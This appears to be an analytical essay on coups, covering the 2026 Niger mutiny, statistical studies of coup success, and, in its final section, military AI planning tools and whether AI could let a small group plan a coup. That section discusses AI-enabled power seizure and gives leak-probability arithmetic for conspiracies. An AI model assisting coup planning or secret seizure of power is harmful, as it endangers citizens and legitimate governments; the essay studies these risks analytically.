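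Accounts differ on how the night began. Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) says attackers first struck the presidential palace and state television, then fell back to Air Base 101 at the capital's airport after the presidential guard repelled them. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) reports that the shooting started around midnight at the airport, where soldiers had taken colleagues hostage. The palace is 12 kilometres from the airport, according to AP, so separate groups may have moved at about the same time.

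The order of events bears on what the soldiers wanted. If they attacked the palace and then retreated to the base, they had probably failed at a coup, but if they began by taking hostages at the base, they may have been mutineers with demands. The defence minister called the affair a "mouvement d'humeur", or fit of temper. Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) describes the palace, the broadcaster and the airport as the usual targets of coups in the region, but suggests that the rebels may have changed their aims during the night. According to Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026), the public evidence does not yet establish an organised plan to take power.

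Savage Minds' *Niger Mutiny Crushed* quotes a government supporter who denies that the palace was attacked. But *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that a security source told AFP the guard had pushed back rebels who tried to get in. If that source is reliable, the events probably meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt.

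State television went off the air for just over an hour on Saturday morning and returned at about 10 a.m. It isn't clear who interrupted it. The rebels never gained full control of the broadcasters and put out no statement, so outsiders had to guess what the fighting was about. Jihadists had already attacked the same airport in January and June.

In testimony that the junta broadcast a few days later, Captain Roger Gabriel of the 1st Parachute Battalion said a Chadian colleague had telephoned to ask whether terrorists were attacking. He also said that the rebels had called to ask for his support shortly before they moved, and that he had refused. allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) describes him reading from notes, so his account deserves some suspicion. If it is true, the rebels were recruiting by private telephone call, which left each officer unsure how many others had agreed.

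According to the Egmont Institute, loyal forces stopped some of the rebels' reinforcements from outside the capital on the road, and the rest set out too late. In Niger in 2023, by contrast, Tiani's side won over well-known commanders one after another in about 24 hours.

### The Russians at the airport

By Saturday the presidential guard had secured the palace but not the base. Wassim Nasr, a researcher at the Soufan Center, told the Associated Press that the rebels there outnumbered the guardsmen sent against them and that it was unclear who was in control. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* says that some army units hesitated and that one battalion reportedly refused to assault the base.

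The Africa Corps, a force under Russia's defence ministry, had between 200 and 300 people in the country and its headquarters was in the same airport complex. Its troops supported the guard on the ground and from the air. According to the Egmont Institute, exploding drones hit the remaining rebels hard and hastened their surrender. Russia's ambassador said Niger had asked for the help. Bakary Sambe of the Timbuktu Institute said in Benin Web TV's *Niger : une mutinerie de militaires matée à Niamey* (2026) that the request came from the base's Nigerien command.

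According to most reports, the government regained control of the base on Saturday evening, although Reuters' *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026) gives Sunday. Algeria then sent four Su-30 fighters, a transport aircraft and a tanker, which landed after the fighting was over. An analyst quoted in New Lines Magazine's *The Real Coup in Niger Was Algeria's* (2026) called the flight a demonstration of support and "technically not an intervention".

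Pape Ibrahima Kane, a governance expert, thinks the junta would have fallen without the Russians. Cascais and Barry (2026), in *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military*, are more cautious because the guard and other loyal troops did much of the fighting. They conclude that Russian help was probably decisive for the speed of the victory. But that speed may have saved Tiani. The guard had kept him in power through the night but could not quickly retake the base, and a longer fight would have given hesitant units more time to join the rebels.

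### What the soldiers complained about

The rebels published no demands, so their motives have to be inferred from earlier complaints by soldiers in the same units and region. In May 2025 troops near Termit, in the east, took their officers captive. Radio France Internationale reported complaints about equipment, late pay and malnutrition. A month later the garrison at Téra refused to go on missions and demanded suitable weapons, reliable intelligence, punctual salaries and plenty of ammunition. Soldiers from Téra took part in the August 2026 attempt. In July 2026 another unit had refused to leave Niamey for forward bases, citing a lack of heavy equipment.

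The scholar Abdoulaye Sounaye told Cascais and Barry that most soldiers earned less than €150 a month. One soldier told them that a patrol of three vehicles might face 20 to 100 motorcycles. Janes counted an average of 33 deaths a month in the security forces between the 2023 coup and July 2026, compared with nine a month in the three years before the coup. According to an analysis published by allAfrica (2026), front-line troops also resented the presidential guard, which had received the best equipment and the safest postings since the coup.

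State television later displayed what it called a "real arsenal of war" belonging to the BSR-COS. The display does not refute the complaints, because a unit can have enough weapons to fight in the capital for a day and still lack the air support, vehicles and replacements it needs for a long campaign. Logistics was a reason for this rebellion, while in Algiers it had been one of the rebels' practical problems. The failed coup did not remove that reason, and Janes thinks officers are likely to try again.

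Much else remains disputed. State television said dozens of soldiers had died or been arrested, but did not give separate figures. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Mutinerie au Niger* (2026) reports that the government acknowledged civilian victims in early September. In his testimony, Gabriel accused France, Benin, Ivory Coast and Chad of supporting the rebels, but he offered no proof and France denied it. On 11 September Tiani dismissed the head of the armed forces, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, without giving a reason. Ben Hammou's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) recounts that a junior officer had confronted Barmou in 2025 about the resources available to troops.

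### Broadcasts and outside help

Tigri's men had the best platform of the three groups, but it helped them little. CAPSAT's officers succeeded with a video, the kind of message that Singh thought too weak to work for Juan Guaidó. The outcomes differed partly because officers could check what they heard. An officer in Antananarivo who doubted the video could learn that soldiers were in the square with the protesters, that the minister had accepted the new army chief and that the president had gone. In Cotonou, callers from the barracks learned that the general staff was still giving orders.

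Plotters can "make a fact", in Singh's phrase, only while other officers cannot easily find out whether the plotters' claim is true. The only officer known to have congratulated Tigri had made calls that nobody answered. The Nigerien rebels, by contrast, made no public claim for other officers to believe or check. A broadcast might have won them some of the hesitant units, but everyone would also have learned from it that Tiani was still free.

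The foreign forces did not fit another of Singh's assumptions, that both sides in a coup belong to the same army and are reluctant to kill each other. Nasr observed that a foreign force can more easily carry out full-scale repression. In Niger, the Russians attacked a base that a Nigerien battalion had reportedly refused to assault. Talon wanted the Nigerian strikes partly for their precision, but also said that his side must not kill fellow soldiers whom it knew well. In both countries, foreigners did work that local troops were reluctant to do or could not do without heavy losses. The analyst Kiria Borak told New Lines that each use of the Africa Corps against a country's own citizens risks creating a new nationalist grievance.

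Outside help also has to arrive in time. Nigerian jets could reach Cotonou from across the border within hours. In Niamey, the rebels held the air base for much of Saturday, which would have made it hard to fly in a rescue force, but the Russians were already there. Algeria's aircraft came too late to affect the fighting.

Both rulers were still free to ask for help, and a guard force had protected each of them through the first attack. Rajoelina no longer had enough loyal troops for a foreign force to support, and a French aircraft reportedly took him out of the country. ECOWAS had faced a similar difficulty in Niger in 2023, when Bazoum was already a prisoner of his own guard. Obasi recalls in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* that Tinubu's efforts to dislodge the plotters failed amid divisions at home and in the region.

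## What larger samples of coups show

A single case can show how a coup failed, but not how often coups fail that way. Several things usually go wrong on the same night, and each can look decisive afterwards. To separate their effects, political scientists compare hundreds of coups with the far more numerous years in which nobody attempted one.

### Counting coups

Powell and Thyne's list, which they still update, contains 491 coup attempts between 1950 and 2023, of which 245 (49.9 per cent) succeeded. Attempts are rare, since the list covers more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). They have also become rarer. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) uses the same list and counts 123 attempts in the 1960s and 22 in the 2010s.

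A newer dataset, Colpus, by Chin, Carter and Wright, also records whether the plotters wanted to replace only the leader or remove the whole ruling group. Eschenauer-Engler (2023), in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises*, uses it to study 213 coup attempts by soldiers in autocracies between 1965 and 2010, of which 48 per cent succeeded. A third dataset, described by Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), covers all countries from 1950 to 2017 and was partly a check on the earlier lists.

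The number of coup attempts has fallen sharply, but the success rate has stayed fairly stable. If governments had become better at defeating coups, we would expect a larger share of attempts to fail.

### Plotters choose their moment

Plotters wait until they think they can win, and many officers who would like to seize power never get such a chance. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the data include only the coups that plotters chose to attempt.

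*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models a small core of plotters who act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. In this model, the success rate of coups reflects what plotters stand to gain and lose, and we can learn nothing from it about the governments they attack.

A version of the officer's calculation in Singh's coordination game applies to the person who starts the coup. He keeps what he has if he does nothing, while an attempt gains him G with probability p and otherwise loses him P. He therefore attempts the coup when pG − (1 − p)P > 0, or equivalently when p > P / (G + P). If G equals P, the threshold is one-half, close to the success rate in the data.

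Suppose that plotters in one country see an even chance of success in 20 years out of a hundred, while plotters in another, where the ruler is better protected, see one in only four. If they attempt a coup each time, the first country has 20 attempts and about ten successful coups, and the second has four attempts and about two. The second country has a fifth as many successful coups, but the success rate is 50 per cent in both, so anyone who looked only at success rates would conclude that the protection was useless.

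Harsher punishment raises the threshold. If G is 6 and P rises from 6 to 12, the threshold goes from one-half to two-thirds. Plotters then try less often, but a larger share of their attempts succeed.

Capozza's claim is probably too strong. Success rates differ widely between countries. In Powell and Thyne's data up to 2023, plotters succeeded in nine of 13 attempts in Haiti and none of 13 in Venezuela. If each Venezuelan attempt had had an even chance, the probability of 13 failures would be about one in 8,000. Those plotters either misjudged their prospects or had unusually little to lose. Some plotters also cannot wait. Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president in 1971 when the president was trying to remove him from his command, and the Turkish plotters of 2016 started early because the authorities had discovered the plot. Someone who expects to be arrested may accept worse odds because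 doing nothing is also risky.

Coups can also differ widely in their chances of success once they have begun, even if the average is near one-half. Plotters may launch at even odds and then find the president at home, or learn that he left ten minutes earlier.

### Fewer attempts, for which reason?

Fewer coups could mean that governments are stronger or that power is less worth taking. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo's *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) tries to separate these explanations, which it calls feasibility and desirability. In its model, an attempt takes place if overthrowing the government would benefit the participants. Each potential participant then gets a private, slightly inaccurate impression of the government's strength, and joins if the government looks weak enough. The coup succeeds if enough people join.

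If everyone knew the government's strength exactly, "everyone joins" and "nobody joins" could both be stable, as in the example of the ten units. The model adds private errors because, if these are small enough, only one pattern is stable, in which people join when their estimate of the government's strength is below a certain cut-off and stay out when it is above.

When the errors are tiny, an officer at the cut-off can't tell how his impression compares with everyone else's, so he considers every level of support from none to all equally likely. With the stakes used earlier (G = 2, P = 6 and D = 4), he needs at least an even chance of success to join. In a large army, the coup therefore succeeds if it needs the support of fewer than half the officers, and fails if it needs more.

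This gives researchers something to estimate, but people may not reason this way. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that found only limited support for such predictions. In the first stage of their model, the decision to attempt a coup depends on the benefits and not on the chance of winning, which is also hard to reconcile with Capozza's account. If plotters hold back because governments have become harder to beat, researchers using the model could mistake this for a loss of interest in power.

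### Generals and colonels

Singh divides coups by whether their leaders are at the top, middle or bottom of the military hierarchy. He finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often. Generals meet one another regularly and can send orders down an existing chain of command. Middle-ranking officers control their own troops directly but have to win over their peers, and junior officers cannot count on anyone outside their unit to obey them.

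Sutton pointed instead to the larger forces that generals command. A third explanation is selection. A general already has rank, income and influence, so he gains less from a coup than a colonel would and needs better odds to attempt one. If the colonel's G is 6 and the general's is 3, and both would lose 6 if they failed, the colonel acts when the chance of success reaches one in two, while the general waits for two in three. Coups led by generals would then succeed more often even if rank did not help them carry out the coup. Capozza also uses selection to explain why the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rates.

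Rank probably also helps during the coup itself. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, finds that coups led by generals capture the country's leader much more often than other coups. He suggests this is because generals know the government's weak points and its plans for stopping a coup.

### More armoured vehicles, fewer coups

Choulis and colleagues find that armies with more armoured vehicles per soldier attempt fewer coups. They compared the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground troops in countries around the world from 1979 to 2019 with Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts. At least one attempt took place in 155 of the 6,153 country-years they studied.

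The estimated chance of a coup attempt in a given year falls from 3.5 per cent where the army has no armoured vehicles to 1.8 per cent where it has roughly three per 100 soldiers, the 75th percentile. At the highest ratio in the data, the chance is about 0.6 per cent. These estimates hold military spending, national income, population and type of government constant.

Choulis and colleagues consider three explanations, which match the three theories of coups that Singh compared. If a coup is like a battle, armour should encourage plotters by making them stronger. If it is like an election among officers, armour might keep them content. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their soldiers "toys". But the effect remains when spending is held constant, so generosity towards the army probably isn't the whole explanation.

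They prefer the third explanation, in which a coup is a coordination game and armour makes mistakes more destructive. Plotters recruit in secret and cannot be sure who will resist. If two lightly armed units misjudge each other, one may back down after a few shots, but if both have tanks, the mistake can destroy a large part of the army and of the capital. Officers also know roughly which units have armour, so a small group will find it harder to convince them that resistance is hopeless.

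A clash of this kind hurts the plotters even if they win. Suppose it reduces a plotter's payoff by 2 whatever the outcome, and that he otherwise gains 6 if the coup succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. If p is his chance of success, he acts only if 6p − 6(1 − p) − 2 > 0, so p must be above two-thirds, where without the clash it would only have to be above one-half. His chance of success is the same as before, but fewer opportunities meet the higher threshold.

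Tanks are also awkward in a city because they are easy to notice and usually have to come from bases outside it, since they need space to train. Greece moved its armour training unit out of Athens in 1975 for that reason. Plotters have sometimes left their vehicles behind. Those who overthrew Ghana's government in 1966 attacked the president's residence with infantry to avoid detection.

Choulis and colleagues find that armour has no effect on coup success in a model that allows for selection, even though these practical problems should make coups fail more often. The result fits better with the idea that armour discourages plotters from attempting a coup than with the idea that it makes a coup harder to carry out. Alternatively, the extra firepower and delays might cancel each other out.

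The finding is of little use for forecasting. Choulis and colleagues tested their model ten times on held-back data, and leaving vehicles out improved the forecasts in three of the runs. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (2016), Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt tested 66 proposed causes of coups in about three million combinations. Their work is a reason for broader caution, because a factor can look important in one statistical model and lose its effect when researchers add other factors.

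### Does censorship protect a ruler?

Singh suspected that coups might succeed more often where the government has a monopoly on broadcasting. Plotters who capture the only station can address the whole country, and nobody can contradict them. He did not have the data to test this.

Eschenauer-Engler instead expected censorship to hinder plotters. Before a coup, plotters need to know how unpopular or divided the government is, and a tightly controlled press hides this. Once the coup has begun, officials who are used to directing the news may be better at getting their own version out. In March 1977, plotters in Thailand announced on the radio that they had taken over. Members of the ruling junta then went on the air to show that they were still in charge, and the coup failed within hours.

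She measured control with the Varieties of Democracy project's ratings of how hard each government tried to censor print and broadcast media. Her statistical model has two linked parts, one for whether soldiers attempt a coup in a given year and one for whether they succeed. More censorship goes with fewer attempts and less success. In her fullest version, the coefficients are −0.169 for attempts and −0.202 for success. They show the direction of each effect but are not percentage points.

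Linking the two parts helps deal with selection by allowing for unmeasured conditions that affect both whether soldiers attempt a coup and whether they succeed. Eschenauer-Engler estimates a correlation of 0.88 between the unmeasured influences on attempts and those on success, so whatever else encouraged soldiers to try also tended to help them win. Plotters who know things about their chances that researchers cannot see would produce this pattern. The method assumes that the time since the last coup affects whether soldiers try again but has no separate effect on whether they win. However, a recent coup that left the army divided could affect both.

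The effect on success comes mainly from coups that aimed to remove the whole ruling group. She found no consistent effect when plotters wanted only a new leader. Her explanation is that such plotters usually belong to the ruling group and can privately sound out the people they need, while outsiders have to persuade officers they don't know and depend more on public broadcasts.

The result for attempts is firmer than the result for success. When she measured media bias against the opposition instead of censorship, attempts were still rarer under tight control. The effect on success disappeared for coups as a whole, but remained for coups against the whole ruling group. When she measured how often the media criticised the government, the effect on success disappeared for those coups too.

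None of this refutes Singh, because censorship is not the same as monopoly. A country can have a dozen stations that all repeat the government's line, or a single station that the government supervises carelessly. A closely guarded monopoly broadcaster may be hard for plotters to seize but very useful to them once they have it. According to Eschenauer-Engler, there are still no worldwide data on media monopolies that cover long periods.

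Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin argue in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* that a partly free press can protect a ruler. In their model, citizens who learn that their ruler is good will protest to bring him back after a coup, and officers who foresee this may decide not to attempt one. Turkey in 2016 is one of their examples, and private television did help Erdoğan there. But they support their argument with a mathematical model and a few illustrations, which cannot outweigh the evidence from 213 cases.

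In the model, rulers allow more press freedom when they fear a coup, which could explain why looser media appeared alongside frequent coup attempts in those cases. Eschenauer-Engler used the previous year's censorship to predict each coup, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because a ruler can foresee a coup attempt more than a year ahead.

A government's popularity may also explain both. The Strategy Bridge's review of Singh cites the failed coups against Jerry Rawlings in Ghana and suggests that plotters may struggle to find a convincing message against a popular government.

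### Guards and rival forces

Luttwak wrote that even one loyal formation could defeat a coup. Counterbalancing is meant to provide such a formation by keeping armed forces close to the capital and outside the army's chain of command. Their members often have better pay or equipment than ordinary soldiers and would lose it if the ruler fell, so they have a reason to fight even when the army is wavering. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, tested several kinds of coup-proofing on data from 1961 to 2008 and concluded that coup-proofing prevents coups. According to Matthews, earlier work by the political scientist Erica De Bruin found rival forces particularly effective at resisting coups already under way.

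Matthews studied how presidential guards, one kind of rival force, affect coups. He used news reports, biographies and histories to determine whether the plotters ever captured the leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. With other factors held at typical values, plotters had about an 84 per cent chance of success if they captured the leader and about 25 per cent if they did not. A presidential guard reduced the chance of capture from 56 per cent to 28 per cent. In coups led by a general, a guard reduced it from 69 per cent to 39 per cent.

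Together, these figures suggest that a coup's chance of success would be about 58 per cent without a guard (0.56 × 84 plus 0.44 × 25) and about 42 per cent with one. This assumes that capturing the leader causes success, which is only partly true, because plotters who are already winning will also find him easier to catch.

A large force does not protect a leader if it is in the wrong place. In Bangladesh in 1975, President Mujib had built up a militia of 30,000 to balance the army but had no guard unit at his house, and two battalions killed him there within hours. South Vietnam's President Diem survived an attack in 1960 because his guard held the palace until loyal divisions arrived. Matthews also finds that the total number of rival forces does not predict whether a coup succeeds once he accounts for capture.

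His figures for guards leave out coups in which the guard itself took part, because a guard can't be expected to protect the leader from its own plot. This makes sense for measuring how well guards fight, but it overstates how well they protect leaders overall, since guards sometimes carry out coups themselves, as Niger's presidential guard did in 2023.

Setting up rival forces may also provoke the army they are meant to restrain. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats military retaliation as a serious risk for the ruler and the timing as essential. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin finds that coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but that an armed rival force makes civil war more likely. If a guard has good reason to fight and the army doesn't back down, the restraint Singh expects between soldiers of the same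 army may fail. Powell adds that authoritarian rulers are more likely to face an insurgency when they divide their forces heavily and the risk of a coup is high.

### Arms, command and proximity

Capozza argues that how much a person matters in a coup depends on arms, command and proximity. Extra people who have none of these add nothing, so in his phrase "a mass mob is not a small coup". Mujib's militia had men and arms, but too few of its men were near him when the shooting started. In Madagascar in 2025, the president withstood protests and lost power only after an army corps changed sides.

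The crowds there still made it harder for officers to stay loyal. This is consistent with Capozza's claim if crowds matter only by influencing what soldiers choose. Turkey is more difficult to reconcile with the claim, because unarmed people stood in front of a base in Ankara and the tanks did not come out. Large crowds may therefore help to stop a coup even if they add little to an attempt to seize power.

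Many coups have civilian supporters. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug — It's a Feature* notes that demonstrators supporting Niger's 2023 coup outnumbered those who had earlier called for the president's return. Its author collected data on civilian involvement in every successful military coup since 1950. Without failed coups for comparison, such data can show that civilian support is common but not that it helps coups succeed.

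In Capozza's model, a reputation for cruelty can also help a coup, because officers who expect the winners to purge anyone who held back will hurry to join. In the joining officer's calculation, raising D from 4 to 10 lowers his threshold from one-half to one-third. But a cruel enough junta will frighten its own supporters too. If the officer would lose 6 by joining even a successful coup, perhaps because he expects to be purged next, the threshold rises to 0.6 and he stays out.

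### Roads, networks and depots

These studies do not measure who controlled a particular road, telephone network or fuel depot during a coup. Choulis and colleagues have data on how many armoured vehicles each army had, but say that no data exist on which units held them or where. Eschenauer-Engler's ratings cover censorship of newspapers and broadcasters, and her sample ends in 2010, so it provides little evidence about coups in which most officers carry a smartphone.

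Most of the measures are also yearly, while a few minutes can decide whether a coup succeeds. A dataset that described South Korea in 2024 by the size of its army and the freedom of its press would not show that a colonel delayed the helicopters during that year's coup attempt. Powell and Thyne would exclude the attempt altogether because it was a self-coup.

Matthews's work suggests that researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording, from accounts of each coup, who held the airport or the main transmitter, and when. Control of a network would be harder to code than the capture of a president because it is often partial. In Algiers in 1961, the rebels stopped a consul from telephoning abroad, but the government's representative could still call Paris. It is hardest to recover what undecided officers expected while the outcome was still open, which Singh had to reconstruct from interviews.

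## AI planning tools in armed forces

Before troops can move, someone has to decide which units go where, by what route, when, and with how much fuel. Staff officers make these plans, and software now does a growing share of the work. Coup plotters need plans too, but each extra planner is another person who knows about the plot. How much AI helps them therefore depends partly on how much of the planning it can do and partly on whether they were already short of planners.

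### From sensor data to a draft order

Armies have used computers to support decisions since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) explains that early systems relied on elaborate decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from data. The newer systems can combine reports from many sources, then generate and rank possible plans, which soldiers call courses of action.

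The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, it puts data from drones, satellites, radar and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets and an officer checks the labels. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike each target by distance, time and fuel, and the officer can send the order from the same screen. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first ran the programme, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

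Military planning tools now use language models to summarise intelligence reports, answer questions in plain English and draft courses of action. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) quotes a description of Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme led by Scale AI, as also able to "produce draft operations plans and orders" and to test them in simulated war games. DefenseScoop reported in March 2025 that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would get it first. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since given Scale AI a $500 million contract for help with data and decisions, five times the size of the previous one. It isn't clear how much of that money is for Thunderforge, and there seem to be no public figures on the quality of its draft orders.

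People still check the labels, choose between the plans and approve the strikes. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran in 2026, said AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. But he said humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human planners in a series of short experiments called DASH. For DASH 2, in August 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. In an official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, Henley (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in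 an hour.

Planners do not need 300 plans for one problem, so the value of this speed depends on how many of the plans would work. Henley says the software is about as accurate as people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the AI's plans were not fully workable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. If an expert needed five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as people took to write their three.

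In DASH 3, held the following month, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable.

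Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and had them work outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also reworked the briefing documents and spreadsheets so that its software could read them. The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, so it is weak evidence of how a typical tool performs.

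Plotters also work under stress on a problem they have never practised, so the conditions may resemble a coup more than ordinary staff work. They would have to prepare their own data, though, and much of what they most need to know, such as which colonels will join, isn't recorded anywhere.

Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for real staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. If all 13 steps took equally long, doing one of them instantly would shorten the work by less than 8 per cent. In May 2026 the Air Force combined three functions, from identifying objects to proposing courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one captain said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. This was his impression, and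 the Air Force was still analysing its data.

### The war with Iran

The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the largest known use of these tools in war. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that American forces had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS says the first day's total of more than 1,000 was ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven and the language model Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations".

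Maven's contribution to the number of strikes is an inference, even though the strikes themselves were counted. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and nobody can rerun the campaign without it.

An older claim bears more directly on staff size. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. She reports that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. However, she doesn't publish the measure she used, and she is comparing an exercise with a real war. The cell also only found and chose targets, while other people had to fly, fuel and arm the aircraft.

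Small staffs have fewer people to catch mistakes. A strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war on Iran killed more than 170 people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a failure to update intelligence maps as the most likely explanation, and it remains unclear whether AI contributed. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) repeats a CNN report that an American special operations analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, and that the chatbot's false warning of nuclear smuggling nearly led to a clash with China.

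### Language models as staff officers

The Air Force's tools were built for narrow tasks, whereas a small group would be more likely to have a general-purpose language model. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of these models on the first step of American joint planning. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief setting out the tasks, constraints, risks and unanswered questions. Another AI model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items that experts had prepared for ten such crises. Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge.

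The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. The 16 models in the main test passed 58 per cent of the items whose answers appeared in a single document, but only 33 per cent of those requiring a judgment no document contained. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. For instance, one set of documents named seven partner governments, but a model's brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". The models did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know (31 per cent) and which decisions lay ahead (38 per cent). They also did poorly at analysing the available forces and resources (41 per cent).

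No human planners took the test, so these scores don't show that the models are worse than people. A team would need a week or more to write one brief. Planners also disagree about what makes a good brief. When four of them graded the same sample, their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People leave things out too. The French paratroopers who seized Algiers in 1961 forgot the telephones in the governor's palace.

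Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and scored their decisions from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities, and 0.93 in wars between states and 0.84 in civil conflicts. A coup usually takes place in a capital city, among people who serve the same state, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to performance in a coup. Small models running on a laptop scored 0.16 or less in cities. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

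The scoring covered target choice, resource use, timing and the protection of one's own troops. It did not cover whether the troops would obey, which a coup plotter cannot take for granted the way an ordinary planner usually can.

An AI-generated plan could also go wrong by targeting civilians. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three older models, and all three sometimes chose to attack civilian targets. In a coup, such a plan would be foolish as well as criminal, because officers who expect to fire on civilians have more reason to stay out.

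### Fewer planners, fewer leaks?

There are no public reports of a coup planned with AI, but this is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because successful plotters might not admit to it. The closest known case is from South Korea. According to Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President's Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About 'Martial Law'*, prosecutors said that Lee Kwang-woo, the head bodyguard in the presidential security service, asked ChatGPT about martial law and the dissolution of the National Assembly two hours before President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024.

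If the prosecutors are right, Lee probably had some idea that martial law was coming, but his questions are not evidence that ChatGPT helped plan it. The paperwork did not need a large staff. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, drafted the declaration and an address to the nation himself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon Suk-yeol Discusses 'Emergency Martial Law' Nine Times with Kim Yong-hyun*.

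AI could still help plotters by reducing the number of people who have to know. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own systems, contrasts traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with an AI-enabled coup that a small group could organise. The appeal of a smaller group is easy to see with some arithmetic. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that a given person does not expose it is 0.98, so with n confidants the chance of exposure is

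1 − 0.98ⁿ.

With 100 confidants this is 87 per cent, and with ten it is 18 per cent.

Most of that benefit disappears if the software replaces only planners. Suppose ten of the 100 confidants are planners, and AI lets one person do the work of all ten. Then 91 people still know about the plot, and the chance of exposure is 84 per cent. The table shows that this holds for other assumptions about how likely each person is to give the plot away.

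| Chance that each confidant exposes the plot | 10 confidants | 91 confidants | 100 confidants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 60% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 84% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 99% |

The percentages in the first column are invented, and nobody has good data on the true ones. The risks that different confidants pose are also not independent. If the main danger is that the intelligence service is already watching the ringleader, adding or removing a few people makes less difference. Some confidants are much riskier than others, and a trusted aide who helps write the plan may be safer than a stranger who has to carry it out. The tip-off about the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey came from an army aviation officer, and the plotters would still have needed pilots if they had used planning software.

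Plotters can also keep a plan secret by telling people late, as Kim Yong-hyun did in South Korea. Faster planning would not have got his helicopters past the airspace controllers, who would still have had to know about the flights beforehand or decide on the night whether to allow them.

### The people a plan depends on

The Turkish indictments name 38 members of the council behind the 2016 coup attempt, and the general staff's first count put the forces involved at 8,000 people. Even if all 38 had been full-time planners and software had replaced them, the number of people taking part would have fallen by less than 0.5 per cent.

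Faster planning might have helped the Turkish plotters more than a smaller planning staff. They had to start more than six hours early, and a tool that could quickly rework their plan would have been useful. But they soon ran short of troops, and a revised plan could not have made more available.

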